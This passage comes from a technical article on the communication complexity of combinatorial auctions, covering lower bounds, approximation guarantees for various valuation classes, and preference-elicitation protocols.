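ln 2 · exp(*m*/(2*n*²) − 2 ln *n*) bits.

| Bidders | Items | Lower bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 26 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 200 | 5,200 |
| 3 | 400 | 340 million |
| 10 | 400 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 500 million |

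With three bidders and forty items, the bound is less than one bit, which is no restriction. With 400 items, it is 340 million bits, or 43 megabytes. The formula is exponential in the number of items *m* for any fixed number of bidders *n*, but that growth only matters once *m* is well above *n*².

The allocation problem can be hard even where the table's figure is low. For two bidders and forty items, the formula gives 26 bits, although the earlier argument showed that the same guarantee takes 138 billion bits. The figures differ because the two arguments find divisions differently. With two bidders, pairing each half-sized bundle with the remaining items gives 138 billion suitable divisions, while the random method establishes only 74.

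We also can't assume that much communication is needed where the formula gives no useful bound. For three bidders and forty items, selling everything as one bundle guarantees a third of the maximum total value, and guaranteeing more than half requires 138 billion bits. Neither bound shows how much communication a 40% guarantee would require. Nisan and Segal pointed out that their results, unlike NP-hardness, apply to any given number of items and not just to the limit of very large problems. This is an advantage of the two-bidder bound, but the bound for *n* bidders may be uninformative at realistic sizes.

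### The best share with many bidders

Selling everything as one bundle guarantees only 1% of the greatest welfare when there are 100 bidders. Another simple rule can do better. In each round, every remaining bidder names the bundle of unsold items with the highest ratio of value to the square root of the number of items in it. The bidder with the highest ratio takes its bundle and leaves. This guarantees 1/√*m* of the greatest welfare regardless of the number of bidders, and it takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 announcements of a bundle and its value, or 5,050 for 100 bidders.

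Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham introduced the rule in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* and proved the guarantee for bidders who each want one particular bundle. The square root is a compromise between two ways of ranking bids. Suppose there are 100 items. If the seller ranks bids by total value, a bid of 1.01 for everything beats 100 separate bids of 1 for single items. If the seller ranks them by value per item, a bid of 1.01 for one item beats a bid of 100 for everything. Both outcomes lose about 99% of the greatest possible welfare. With the square root, a bid for everything beats single-item bids of 1 if it exceeds 10 and loses to them if it is below 10, so the auction achieves at least a tenth of the greatest possible welfare in both situations.

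Which rule has the better guarantee depends on whether there are more than √*m* bidders:

| Items | Bidders | Everything as one bundle | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 33% | 16% |
| 40 | 20 | 5% | 16% |
| 400 | 3 | 33% | 5% |
| 400 | 100 | 1% | 5% |

These are worst-case figures, and Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham expected the square-root rule to do much better on realistic bids, but its guarantee leaves little room for improvement. Nisan (2002), in *The communication complexity of approximate set packing and covering*, showed that polynomial communication can guarantee a fraction of the optimal value equal to the larger of 1/*n* and roughly 1/√*m*. For any fixed ε > 0, guaranteeing more than the larger of 1/*n* and 1/*m*^(1/2 − ε) takes exponential communication. Blumrosen and Nisan proved that an auctioneer who asks only demand queries can do as well as polynomial communication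 generally allows, while weaker queries fall short.

This limit also concerns growth. It follows from applying the *n*-bidder formula to a group of *m*^(1/2 − ε) bidders and assuming that all other bidders value everything at zero. With ε = 0.1 and a million items, the group has 251 bidders and the formula gives less than one bit. With 100 million items, it gives only 122 bits. For an auction of ordinary size, the formula therefore does not rule out a protocol that uses little communication and has a better guarantee than 1/√*m*.

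### Good results on average

A seller who knows the probability of each combination of valuations may care more about expected welfare and the expected number of bits than about the worst case. For some distributions, high expected welfare takes very few bits. Suppose there are two bidders and forty items, and a fair coin toss decides whether each 20-item bundle is worth 0 or 1 to each bidder. Any given even split then has a one in four chance of giving both bidders a bundle worth 1. The seller can propose splits at random and ask each bidder for a yes or no. On average this takes four proposals and eight bits, compared with 138 billion bits in the worst case.

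But Nisan and Segal proved that for every number of items *m* and bidders *n*, there is a distribution under which achieving an expected share of 1/*n* + ε takes at least *c* · exp(*m*/(2*n*²) − 5 ln *n*) bits on average. They did not specify the fixed positive number *c*, so the bound shows how communication grows but gives no numerical minimum for a particular auction.

The proof starts from the fact that set disjointness is hard even for randomized protocols that sometimes err. This can be viewed as a game in which one player chooses a protocol and the other chooses the lists. If no random mixture of protocols does well against every choice of lists, then by the minimax theorem some random mixture of lists is hard for every protocol. Nisan and Segal then kept only the cases in which all the bidders share a free day. In the resulting auctions, the seller knows that some allocation satisfies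 every bidder, and the only difficulty is finding it.

### What independence saves

In those auctions one bidder's valuation may reveal something about another's, because their lists always have an entry in common. Nisan and Segal also considered two bidders with independent valuations, and found that the communication required can still be exponential. They used a 1986 result by László Babai, Peter Frankl and Janos Simon, who constructed independent random lists for which any protocol using fewer than a certain multiple of √*d* bits errs at least 1% of the time. An inefficient allocation loses 1 unit of welfare, and the greatest welfare is at most 2, so a protocol that achieves 99.5% of the greatest expected welfare can err at most 1% of the time. With half-sized bundles in place of days, such a protocol needs a number of bits proportional to the square root of C(*m*, *m*/2).

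For forty items, that square root is about 371,000. The constant is again unknown, but if it were 1, the bidders would need less than four hours of typing instead of 164 years. The result also covers only shares of 99.5% or more. Nisan and Segal thought a much stronger version was probably true, but they did not prove that an expected share of, say, 90% would require a lot of communication when valuations are independent.

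Later work on set disjointness confirmed that independence reduces the communication needed by this much. *Correlation in Hard Distributions in Communication Complexity* (Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck, 2015) proved that a multiple of √*d* bits is always enough for independent lists, so arguments based on independent lists cannot give a better bound for auctions. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gave a shorter proof that shows why fewer bits are enough. If two independent lists almost always share an entry, the two people can assume that they do. Otherwise, each person has a fairly likely group of possible lists, and no list in one group shares an entry with any list in the other. The two groups use separate entries, so one of them uses at most half of the total. If that person's actual list is in the group, both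 people can ignore all the other entries and start again with a problem at most half the size.

The saving shrinks as the lists become more closely related. This relation is usually measured by mutual information, the average number of bits that one list reveals about the other. When it is at most *k*, Hunter and colleagues show that a multiple of √(*d*(*k* + 1)) bits is enough for a fixed error rate, and over a wide range some distributions require that many. Ninety-nine bits of mutual information can raise the number of bits needed roughly tenfold. Disjointness requires as much communication as in the worst case only when the mutual information is comparable to the length of the lists.

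### What a seller already knows

Nisan and Segal wrote that they "do not claim" their hard distributions "to be realistic", and allowed that realistic ones might need less communication. Researchers have since studied that question in simulated auctions. The theorems establish that hard distributions exist, and in such a distribution no single allocation can have a high chance of being efficient before any communication takes place. A seller with a concentrated prior, which puts most of the probability on a few possibilities, may already know of an allocation that is likely to be efficient.

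Suppose two bidders have 0/1 valuations, and the seller believes there is a 90% chance that a particular split will satisfy both. Choosing that split without asking anything yields an expected welfare of at least 1.8, which is at least 90% of the greatest possible welfare, since that never exceeds 2. With two bits, the seller can ask each bidder whether the split is satisfactory and, if either says no, give everything to one of them. That raises the expected welfare to at least 1.9, or 95%. Finding the best allocation in the remaining cases may take billions of bits, but it can add at most 5% of the greatest possible welfare.

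Even a seller without such a prior may know something about the form of the valuations. The hard cases above involve extreme complementarity: a bundle can be worth 1 even though every smaller bundle inside it is worth nothing. If the seller can rule that out, these proofs no longer apply, and a practical amount of communication may secure a much larger share of the maximum welfare.

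## How the structure of values changes the cost

Knowing that no bidder treats the items as complements helps an auctioneer more for some valuation classes than for others. For gross substitutes, the auctioneer can find an efficient allocation with polynomial communication, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of items and bidders. For submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations, polynomial communication can guarantee only a fixed share of the greatest welfare.

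### Gross substitutes and item prices

Under gross substitutes, one price per item can support an efficient allocation, so *m* prices are enough to verify it. Nisan and Segal showed that every protocol needs at least *m* numbers, even when valuations are additive. An additive valuation is its own dual, so the argument for general valuations still applies and shows that each additive valuation needs a different transcript.

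The auctioneer still has to find the prices. Nisan and Segal did this with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the variables. Their program lets bidders receive fractions of bundles. If *xᵢ*(*S*) is the fraction of bundle *S* that goes to bidder *i*, the task is to

maximise the sum of *xᵢ*(*S*) · *vᵢ*(*S*) over all bidders and bundles,

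where the fractions of bundles containing any one item add up to at most 1, and so do the fractions that any one bidder receives.

The linear program can reach a higher total value than any real allocation because it can assign fractions of bundles. In the exposure problem, company 1 values a pair of licences at 100 and company 2 would pay 75 for either one. The program can give company 1 half of the pair and company 2 half of each single licence, for a total of 50 + 37.5 + 37.5 = 125, while the best real allocation yields 100. When there is such a gap, no item prices support an efficient allocation, but the gap never occurs with gross substitutes.

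Every linear program has a companion program with the same optimal value, which mathematicians call its dual (a different idea from the dual of a valuation). Here the dual has a price *pⱼ* for each item and a surplus *wᵢ* for each bidder, and the task is to

minimise *p*₁ + … + *pₘ* + *w*₁ + … + *wₙ*,

where *wᵢ* ≥ *vᵢ*(*S*) − (the prices of the items in *S*), for every bidder *i* and every bundle *S*.

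With thirty items and two bidders, the dual has only 32 variables but more than two billion constraints. The auctioneer doesn't have to list them all, because each constraint involves a single bidder's valuation and one demand query checks all of that bidder's constraints at once. The auctioneer proposes prices and a surplus for each bidder, then asks each bidder which bundle it would buy at those prices. If that bundle would give the bidder more than the proposed surplus, it identifies a violated constraint.

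Suppose bidder 1 values A at 6, B at 5 and the pair at 8, while bidder 2 values them at 5, 2 and 6. The auctioneer proposes prices of 2 for A and 1 for B, with surpluses of 4 for bidder 1 and 3 for bidder 2. Bidder 1 replies that buying both items would give it a surplus of 5. The auctioneer now knows that *w*₁ + *p*(A) + *p*(B) must be at least 8, where *w*₁ is bidder 1's surplus. The auctioneer later proposes prices of 4 and 2, with surpluses of 3 and 1, and neither bidder can get a larger surplus from any bundle. Bidder 1 buys B and bidder 2 buys A. Their total welfare of 10 equals the sum of the prices and surpluses, so no allocation can do better.

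The auctioneer can choose its proposals with the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm that maintains a region containing the solution and tests the point at its centre. A violated constraint rules out at least half of the region, and the algorithm encloses the rest in a smaller region. If no bidder reports a violation, the algorithm rules out the points with a higher total. The number of steps is polynomial in *m* + *n* and in the number of bits per value.

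This gives the value of the maximum welfare but not the allocation that achieves it. To find the allocation, the auctioneer tries giving the first item to each bidder in turn, solves the program again each time, and keeps an assignment that does not lower the total. It repeats this for the other items, and the whole search takes at most *nm* further runs.

Ascending auctions with item prices also work for gross substitutes, but greater precision increases their communication far more than it does for the fastest methods, as in the sale of a single item. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) describes the fastest methods' communication as polylogarithmic in the size of the input, since a full list of values is exponentially long.

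Demand queries can solve the fractional program for any valuations, not just those that meet the gross-substitutes condition, which Nisan and Segal called "very restrictive". The best protocols for XOS and subadditive bidders start by solving this program. The hard part is converting the fractional solution into an allocation of whole bundles.

### Identical items

If the items are identical, a bidder cares only about how many it gets, so its valuation is a list of *m* numbers. The mirror image of such a valuation also depends only on quantity, so exact efficiency requires communicating at least *m* numbers, though a good approximation requires far less communication.

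Suppose two bidders compete for a million identical items, and each values the full set at 1. Each bidder rounds their values down to multiples of 0.005. The rounded values rise from 0 to 1 in at most 200 steps of that size, so each bidder only has to report the quantities at which the steps occur, using 20 bits for each quantity. Together they send at most 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Rounding lowers total welfare by less than 0.01, and the maximum welfare is at least 1, so the auction achieves at least 99% of the maximum. Selling two million items instead would add at most 400 bits.

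Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/(4*m*) of the optimal value for *m* items takes at least *m* − 1 bits. With a million items, coming within one part in four million of the optimum takes about a million bits. This result allows any pattern of values, including a bidder who needs at least 600,000 items to get any use from them. If instead each additional item is worth no more than the one before, a single price per item supports the efficient allocation, and Dobzinski and colleagues note that finding it takes only polylogarithmic communication.

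### Submodular valuations

The mirror-image argument does not carry over directly to submodular valuations, because the mirror image of diminishing returns is increasing returns. Nisan and Segal avoided this problem by varying only the values of bundles containing exactly half the items. With four items, for example, each item alone is worth 0.5, each pair between 0.75 and 1, and each larger bundle 1. The first item a bidder receives then adds 0.5, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, the third at most 0.25, and the fourth nothing. The valuation is therefore submodular for any values of the six pairs within that range.

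Now let bidder 2 value each pair at 1.75 minus bidder 1's value for the other two items. Every even split then yields a welfare of 1.75, while an uneven split yields at most 1.5. The earlier exchange of partners also works when applied only to even splits. It shows that the record must determine how much bidder 1 values each half-sized bundle relative to the others. For *m* items this takes C(*m*, *m*/2) − 1 numbers, or about 138 billion for forty items.

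The differences in value are small, so this construction rules out only very close approximations. It shows that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/(2*m*) of the optimal welfare takes C(*m*, *m*/2) − 1 bits. For forty items, that threshold is 98.75%. Nisan and Segal left open whether polynomial communication could guarantee, for instance, 95%. Shahar Dobzinski and Jan Vondrák proved in *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2012) that any guarantee above 17/18, or 94.4%, requires exponential communication even with two bidders. With many bidders, the limit falls to 1 − 1/(2*e*), or 81.6%.

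A simple protocol guarantees at least half of the optimal welfare. The seller offers the items one at a time in a fixed order, and each goes to the bidder for whom it adds the most value, given what that bidder already has. The bidders report only *nm* numbers in total. Each assignment reduces the welfare still attainable from the remaining items by at most twice the value it adds, so the total cannot fall below half of the optimum, though it can come close. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 1.01, B at 1, and both together at 1.01, while bidder 2 values A at 1 and B at nothing. If the seller offers A first, it goes to bidder 1. B then adds no value for either bidder, so welfare is 1.01 instead of the optimal 2.

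Better guarantees come from the linear program. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate*, list a protocol by Uriel Feige and Jan Vondrák that secures 13/17, or 76.5%, for two bidders and 1 − 1/*e* + 0.00001, or just over 63.2%, for any number of bidders. The last term is tiny, but it shows that 1 − 1/*e* is not the limit. The true limit for many submodular bidders lies between 63.2% and 81.6%, a range that Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025) still gave in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*.

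### XOS valuations and the cost of contention

For XOS valuations with *n* bidders, the limit is known to be exactly 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is 75% for two bidders, 70.4% for three, and approaches 63.2% as *n* grows. The formula comes from the step in which the seller rounds a fractional solution to an actual allocation.

The fractions assigned to each bidder serve as probabilities. If the program gives a bidder half of AB and half of CD, the bidder requests one of the two bundles at random. Different bidders may then request the same item. In the worst case, each of *n* bidders requests an item with probability 1/*n*, so the probability that nobody requests it and its value is lost is (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, or a quarter with two bidders. Feige showed how to settle competing requests so that each bidder keeps any item it requested with probability at least 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*.

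When an XOS bidder loses some items at random, the value lost is on average no more than proportional. One of the additive valuations behind an XOS valuation gives the full value of the requested bundle, and it also gives a lower bound on the value of whatever is left. In the XOS example from the first section, any one or two items were worth 2 and all three were worth 3, so removing one item leaves two-thirds of the items and two-thirds of the value. In the subadditive example, where one, two and three items are worth 2, 3 and 5, removing one item leaves only three-fifths of the value.

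### Two subadditive bidders

With any two bidders, selling all the items as one bundle guarantees half of the maximum welfare. If both bidders are subadditive, the seller can do as well on average by tossing a coin for each item, without asking the bidders anything. Feige's protocol guarantees one half for any number of subadditive bidders, but it needs a much more intricate method of rounding a fractional allocation. An earlier proof had ruled out guarantees above 1/2 + 1/(2*n*) for *n* bidders, which left the range between 1/2 and 3/4 open for two. Ezra and colleagues closed this gap by showing that no two-bidder protocol with less than exponential communication guarantees substantially more than half.

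Beating half the optimal welfare is hard only if there is no bundle *T* such that *T* and the remaining items, valued separately, are worth noticeably more to bidder 1 than the full set. If there is such a bundle, the seller can toss a coin to decide which of the two parts goes to bidder 1 and give the other to bidder 2. On average, bidder 1 receives more than half of its value for the full set, and by subadditivity bidder 2 receives at least half of its own. The total is noticeably more than half the optimum unless bidder 1's values are very small compared with bidder 2's, in which case the seller can give everything to bidder 2.

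In the hard cases, then, the two parts of any division must together be worth about as much as the full set. Ezra and colleagues constructed valuations in which *v*(*T*) + *v*(*M*\\*T*) exactly equals *v*(*M*) for every bundle *T*. The three-item subadditive example has this property, since 2 + 3 = 5. Additive valuations have it too, but they are easy to communicate. The new valuations look additive when the seller divides the full set in two but are far from additive within smaller bundles.

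If both bidders have the same valuation *v* of this kind, every allocation has a welfare of *v*(*M*). Ezra and colleagues found a family of such valuations in which any two different members allow an allocation worth almost 2*v*(*M*). A protocol that guarantees more than half of the optimal welfare must therefore reveal whether the two bidders' valuations are identical. Naming a member of the family takes exponentially many bits. Without randomness, checking whether two strings are equal takes as many bits as each string contains, so a deterministic protocol needs exponential communication.

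Randomized protocols can compare long strings using few bits, by checking a few random combinations of their digits. To extend the bound to these protocols, Ezra and colleagues replaced the equality test with a related problem about nearly identical valuations and proved that it remains hard. They showed that guaranteeing 1/2 + 6/log₂ *m* takes a number of bits at least proportional to *e*^√*m*. They also gave a protocol with polynomial communication that guarantees 1/2 plus a smaller multiple of 1/log *m*, so the 1/log *m* term can be improved only by a constant factor.

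The theorem's limit is weak for auctions of realistic size. With 4,096 items, 1/2 + 6/log₂ *m* equals 1, which no protocol can exceed anyway. The formula falls to the older limit of 75% only at 16.8 million items. A seller with forty items and two subadditive bidders may well be able to guarantee more than half with a modest amount of communication.

### Bidders with short descriptions and items with few takers

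A single-minded bidder, who wants only one particular bundle, can state its whole valuation in one line. Even so, Qiu and colleagues showed that adding such bidders lowers the achievable share of the optimal welfare from 1/2 to 1/3 when the other bidders are subadditive, and from 63.2% to 1/2 when they are XOS.

The construction for XOS bidders arranges the items in a grid. A small version has four XOS bidders, six single-minded bidders and 24 items in four rows and six columns. Each XOS bidder wants items only from its own row and has a long list of pairs of columns, any of which would satisfy it. Each single-minded bidder wants all the items in one column. Suppose columns 5 and 6 are the only pair on all four lists. The seller can then satisfy all four XOS bidders with items from those two columns and keep the other four columns whole for the single-minded bidders. If the seller cannot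 find the common pair, satisfying the XOS bidders takes items from more columns, and each additional column that is broken up leaves another single-minded bidder unsatisfied.

With many more columns, the common set can be a small fraction of the grid. If each group's total value is 1, the best allocation then yields almost 2, while a seller limited to polynomial communication gets little more than 1. The XOS bidders never compete with one another for an item, so the difficulty comes entirely from coordinating their choices to leave whole columns free.

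For subadditive bidders, a simple protocol achieves the limit of 1/3. The seller works out how much value the bidders with short descriptions and the subadditive bidders could produce as separate groups, then serves only the better group. If the first group could produce *X* and the second *Y*, the seller secures the larger of *X* and *Y*/2, which is at least (*X* + *Y*)/3. The guarantee drops from 1/2 to 1/3 only when there are many bidders with short descriptions. When there are only about log *m* of them, the seller can try every choice of which ones to satisfy and still guarantee 1/2.

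Knowing who might want each item can help more than knowing the form of the values. In *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues model bidders as points in a network and each item as a link between the only two bidders who can use it. For XOS bidders, the achievable share rises from 63.2% to 75%, however many bidders there are. For subadditive bidders it stays at one half, and for general valuations the worst case is still 1/*n*, even if each pair of bidders has only one item in common.

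If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, exact efficiency takes little communication even with unrestricted valuations. The bidders work inward from the tips of the branches. Each announces two numbers: the best total for its branch if it wins the item that connects it to the next bidder, and the best total if it does not. The next bidder combines these with its own values and announces two numbers in turn. Complements cause no difficulty here because each branch affects the rest of the auction through a single item. Christodoulou and colleagues showed that in networks only slightly more complicated than trees, guarantees above 80% are impossible with little communication.

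### The bounds side by side

The table gives percentages for many bidders and many items, with the figures for two bidders in brackets where they differ.

| Class | Exact efficiency | Best share known with polynomial communication | Limit on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | Polynomial, at least *m* numbers | 100% | None |
| Identical items | *m* numbers or more | 100%; any fixed share below that takes on the order of log *m* bits | None |
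| Submodular | At least C(*m*, *m*/2) − 1 numbers | Just over 63.2% (76.5%) | 81.6% (94.4%) |
| XOS | At least as much as submodular | 63.2% (75%) | 63.2% (75%) |
| XOS, plus bidders with short descriptions | At least as much as submodular | 50% | 50% |
| Subadditive | At least as much as submodular | 50% | 50% |
| Subadditive, plus bidders with short descriptions | At least as much as submodular | 33.3% (50%) | 33.3% (50%) |
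| General | At least 2^*m* − 1 numbers | The larger of 1/*n* and roughly 1/√*m* | The same |

Only the submodular row still has a gap. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026), dated 6 October 2026, describes the bounds for the main classes in the same terms. On that day OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) calls them a treasure trove for theoretical computer science. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the results in that field and its neighbours, and none of the titles concerns welfare or communication in combinatorial auctions. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which settles questions about computing time but does not change the limits on communication.

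### Can a short description replace the valuation?

The protocols above involve a long exchange of questions and answers. A bidder might prefer to send a single summary of its valuation instead. Computer scientists call such a summary a sketch if it has polynomial length and lets the seller estimate the value of every bundle to within some factor.

For subadditive bidders, a protocol based on sketches can lose a factor on the order of √*m*, as Assadi (2017) notes in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction*. With *m* = 10,000 items, that is roughly 100, compared with 2 for a protocol in which the seller asks questions in stages. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren found a protocol in which each bidder sends one message and the loss is only on the order of the cube root of *m*, or about 22. A message can do better than a sketch because it only has to help the seller choose an allocation and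 can leave most bundles undescribed.

Replacing a subadditive valuation with a simpler one does not solve the problem either. Ezra and colleagues point out that every subadditive valuation can be approximated by an XOS valuation to within a factor of about log *m*, and that no better factor is possible in general. But an XOS valuation may still take exponentially many numbers to write down.

Even with gross-substitutes valuations, bidders may need to send more than one message each to reach the greatest welfare with polynomial communication. Qiu studied matroid-rank valuations, a subclass in which each additional item is worth either 1 or 0. For example, a bidder might want at most one item from each of several categories and value a bundle by the number of categories it covers. That valuation has a short description, but others in the class do not. If two matroid-rank bidders each send a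 single message at the same time, guaranteeing more than 15/16 of the greatest welfare takes exponential communication. Qiu also gave a protocol of this kind that guarantees 77.1% of the greatest welfare with short messages. If the bidders can instead answer questions in turn, they can reach 100% with polynomial communication.

The seller could instead try to learn the valuations from value queries. Suppose there are 10,000 items and 100 bidders, and each bidder has a secret set of 100 items that doesn't overlap with any other bidder's. A bidder's value for a bundle is the largest of three numbers: the number of items in the bundle, capped at 20; 3% of the number of items in the bundle; and the number of items in the bundle that belong to its secret set. This is an XOS valuation. Among bundles of any given size, fewer than one in 100,000 contain enough secret items to affect the answer to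 a value query. A seller who never finds such a bundle can count on a total value of only about 2,200, out of a possible 10,000. If the seller instead set a price of 0.50 on every item and asked each bidder which bundle it wanted, each would ask for its secret set.

For XOS and subadditive bidders, value queries can guarantee only a share of the optimal welfare on the order of 1/√*m* in general, unless the seller asks exponentially many. For submodular bidders, they guarantee 1 − 1/*e*, almost as much as any known protocol. *Uniform Welfare Guarantees Under Identical Subadditive Valuations* (2020) cites a proof that beating a share on the order of 1/*n* takes exponentially many value queries even when all *n* bidders have the same subadditive valuation.

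Demand queries avoid these limits by leaving the bidder to search for its preferred bundle. According to *Implementation in Advised Strategies* (2019), polynomially many value queries are not enough to answer a demand query for an XOS valuation, even to within a factor slightly better than √*m*. A bidder who can judge only one bundle at a time may therefore need exponentially many judgments to answer one demand query.

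## Protocols that ask only what the allocation depends on

An auctioneer can stop asking questions once no possible answer would change the allocation. Several protocols try to find the values that determine the allocation, such as the six that were enough in the three-licence auction. None can beat the worst-case bounds, so proofs of their savings either apply to particular kinds of valuation or compare a protocol with others that ask similar questions.

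### Searching down the rankings

In *Partial-revelation VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions*, Conen and Sandholm (2002) proposed that each bidder name its bundles in order of preference, starting with its favourite. The auctioneer first considers giving every bidder its favourite bundle. If two of those bundles overlap, the auctioneer considers the combinations in which one bidder moves down one place in its ranking, and continues down this ordering of combinations, which is called a lattice.

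A bidder never gains by moving down its own ranking, so no combination is worth more than those above it. The auctioneer keeps a list of the combinations it has reached, asks for the values it needs to compare them, and always checks the most valuable one next. If that combination assigns an item twice, the auctioneer replaces it with the combinations one step below. Otherwise the search ends, because every combination not yet reached lies below one on the list and so cannot be worth more than the one just checked.

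The table shows the top of the lattice for the three-licence auction. Bidder 1's bundles are in the rows and bidder 2's in the columns, with their values in brackets.

| | ABC (6) | AB (5) | AC (5) | BC (5) | A (4) | B (4) | C (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC (11) | 17 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| AB (10) | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | **13** |
| AC (3) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

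Thirteen combinations are worth more than 13, but each assigns at least one licence to both bidders, so the auctioneer rejects it. The auctioneer then reaches AB for bidder 1 and C for bidder 2, and stops. It has checked 14 of the 64 combinations and learned ten of the fourteen values. Bidder 1 never had to value BC or any single licence.

Conen and Sandholm proved that no other method needs fewer of these checks in every auction. The theorem covers only deterministic methods that always find an efficient allocation and explore the lattice in the same way, by moving down one step at a time, querying a combination's value and checking it for overlaps. Any such method must check every combination worth more than the final allocation, because an unchecked one might be feasible. The search checks only those combinations, the final allocation and sometimes others of equal value. Because of these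 ties, another method can need fewer checks in some auctions.

A second theorem covers methods that ask only for the values of feasible allocations, which assign no item twice. The best such method first finds every allocation in which no bidder could get a bundle it prefers without another getting one it likes less, then asks for the value of each. In the three-licence auction, all eight allocations qualify, so the method needs all fourteen values. Asking about infeasible combinations therefore saves four values in this auction.

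Neither theorem counts the work of ranking bundles, although a bidder may struggle to name its next-best bundle among a billion. In the worst case the search also elicits every value, but it appears to need fewer in typical cases. *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Hudson and Sandholm, 2002) reports experiments in which the fraction of the values that the auctioneer needed shrank towards zero as the number of items grew.

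### Finding an allocation and learning a valuation

Learning theorists study how many questions it takes to identify an unknown function. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) compares this with elicitation for two bidders, which can take far fewer questions. Suppose a collector would pay $100 for a complete set of items but at most $50 if any item is missing, and the other bidder would pay at most $50 for everything. No split can be worth more than $100, so the collector should get the whole set. With thirty items, 32 value queries are enough to establish this, one to each bidder about the full set and thirty to the collector about the sets with one item missing.

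The collector's full valuation might have no short description, which biases the comparison slightly against learning. Blum and colleagues therefore also constructed a class in which every valuation is easy to describe. Each bidder has a secret bundle, which is worth 0. Every other bundle with at least as many items is worth 1, and every smaller bundle is worth 0. With 32 items, learning such a valuation can take 565,722,720 value queries, because the auctioneer may have to try almost every bundle of the secret bundle's size to find it.

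Finding an efficient allocation for two such bidders takes at most nine queries. The auctioneer first uses binary search to find the size of bidder 1's secret bundle. It then finds two bundles of that size that are worth 1 to bidder 1, which is easy because only one bundle of that size is worth 0. Finally, it asks bidder 2 to value the items left over from the first of these bundles. If they are worth 1, both bidders are satisfied. If they are worth 0, the auctioneer gives bidder 1 the second bundle instead. This satisfies both bidders if the first leftovers were bidder 2's secret bundle. Otherwise, the leftovers were too few, and no allocation can satisfy both bidders.

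Elicitation is also easy when bidders want only small bundles. Suppose two bidders compete for 32 items, and each bidder's value for a set is its value for the best bundle of at most five items in that set. There are 201,376 possible five-item bundles, and a bidder may value each one differently. If the auctioneer assigns each item by coin toss, there is at least a 1 in 1,024 chance that each bidder's set includes the small bundle it would get in an efficient allocation. The auctioneer can therefore find an efficient allocation with 99% probability by trying 4,714 random splits, with two value queries for each. More generally, the number of queries is polynomial in the number of items, *m*, if the bundles contain at most a constant multiple of log *m* items.

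Large bundles can make elicitation hard even if each bidder wants only a few of them. Suppose a seller has 900 items in a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns. Bidder 1 is satisfied with any complete row and bidder 2 with any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the seller cannot satisfy both. Now suppose the seller tosses a coin for each item, and bidder 1 would also be satisfied with all the items that got heads and bidder 2 with all the items that got tails. The seller can then satisfy both only by dividing the items this way.

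A value query to bidder 1 can reveal something new only if the bundle lacks at least one item from every row and still contains all the heads. All the missing items, at least thirty of them, must then be tails, which has a probability of at most 1 in 2^30. The auctioneer therefore needs more than 500 million value queries on average, although each bidder could describe its preferences with a list of 31 bundles. Blum and colleagues showed that demand queries with one price per item do not solve the problem either. An approximation that is right for almost all bundles would be easy to learn but would not help, because the auctioneer needs to find one particular split.

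For some classes of valuations, a fast elicitation protocol can also be used to learn a valuation quickly. Suppose a bidder is satisfied with any bundle on a secret list, and a learner has found part of the list. The learner can invent a second bidder whose valuation is the dual of the partial list, a construction Nisan and Segal also used in their lower bound. The invented bidder is satisfied with the leftover items exactly when the first bidder's bundle contains nothing on the partial list. Running the protocol on both bidders will therefore either uncover a bundle missing from the partial list or show that the list is complete.

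Therefore, if elicitation is fast for such bidders and their duals, learning is fast too, as long as a valuation stays in the class when bundles are deleted from its list. Learning then takes a number of value queries polynomial in the number of items, the length of the list and the complexity of elicitation. The class with secret exceptions fails this condition because deleting a bundle from one of its lists creates a second exception.

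### Valuations that value queries can learn

For some classes of valuations, value queries can learn the whole valuation in polynomial time, so the auctioneer does not need to work out which values matter. For example, suppose a bidder has several possible jobs, each of which needs certain items and earns a fixed amount, and values a bundle at the total earnings of all the jobs it allows. The auctioneer first asks for the value of all the items together. If this exceeds the total earnings of the jobs found so far, the auctioneer finds another job by removing items one at a time, restoring an item whenever the remaining bundle's value no longer exceeds the total earnings of the known jobs it allows. With thirty items and twenty jobs, this takes at most 601 queries.

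Blum and colleagues also list valuations in which items interact only in groups of up to *k*, for a fixed *k*. If items interact only in pairs, the auctioneer can ask about every single item and every pair, which takes 465 queries for thirty items, and calculate the value of every other bundle from the answers. The list also includes valuations written as certain formulas that mention each item only once.

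The auctioneer does not have to know which of these classes a bidder belongs to. Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that if value queries can learn each of two classes in polynomial time, they can also learn the union of the two in polynomial time. But they also found severely restricted classes that take exponentially many value queries to learn.

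### An auction that builds a list of bids

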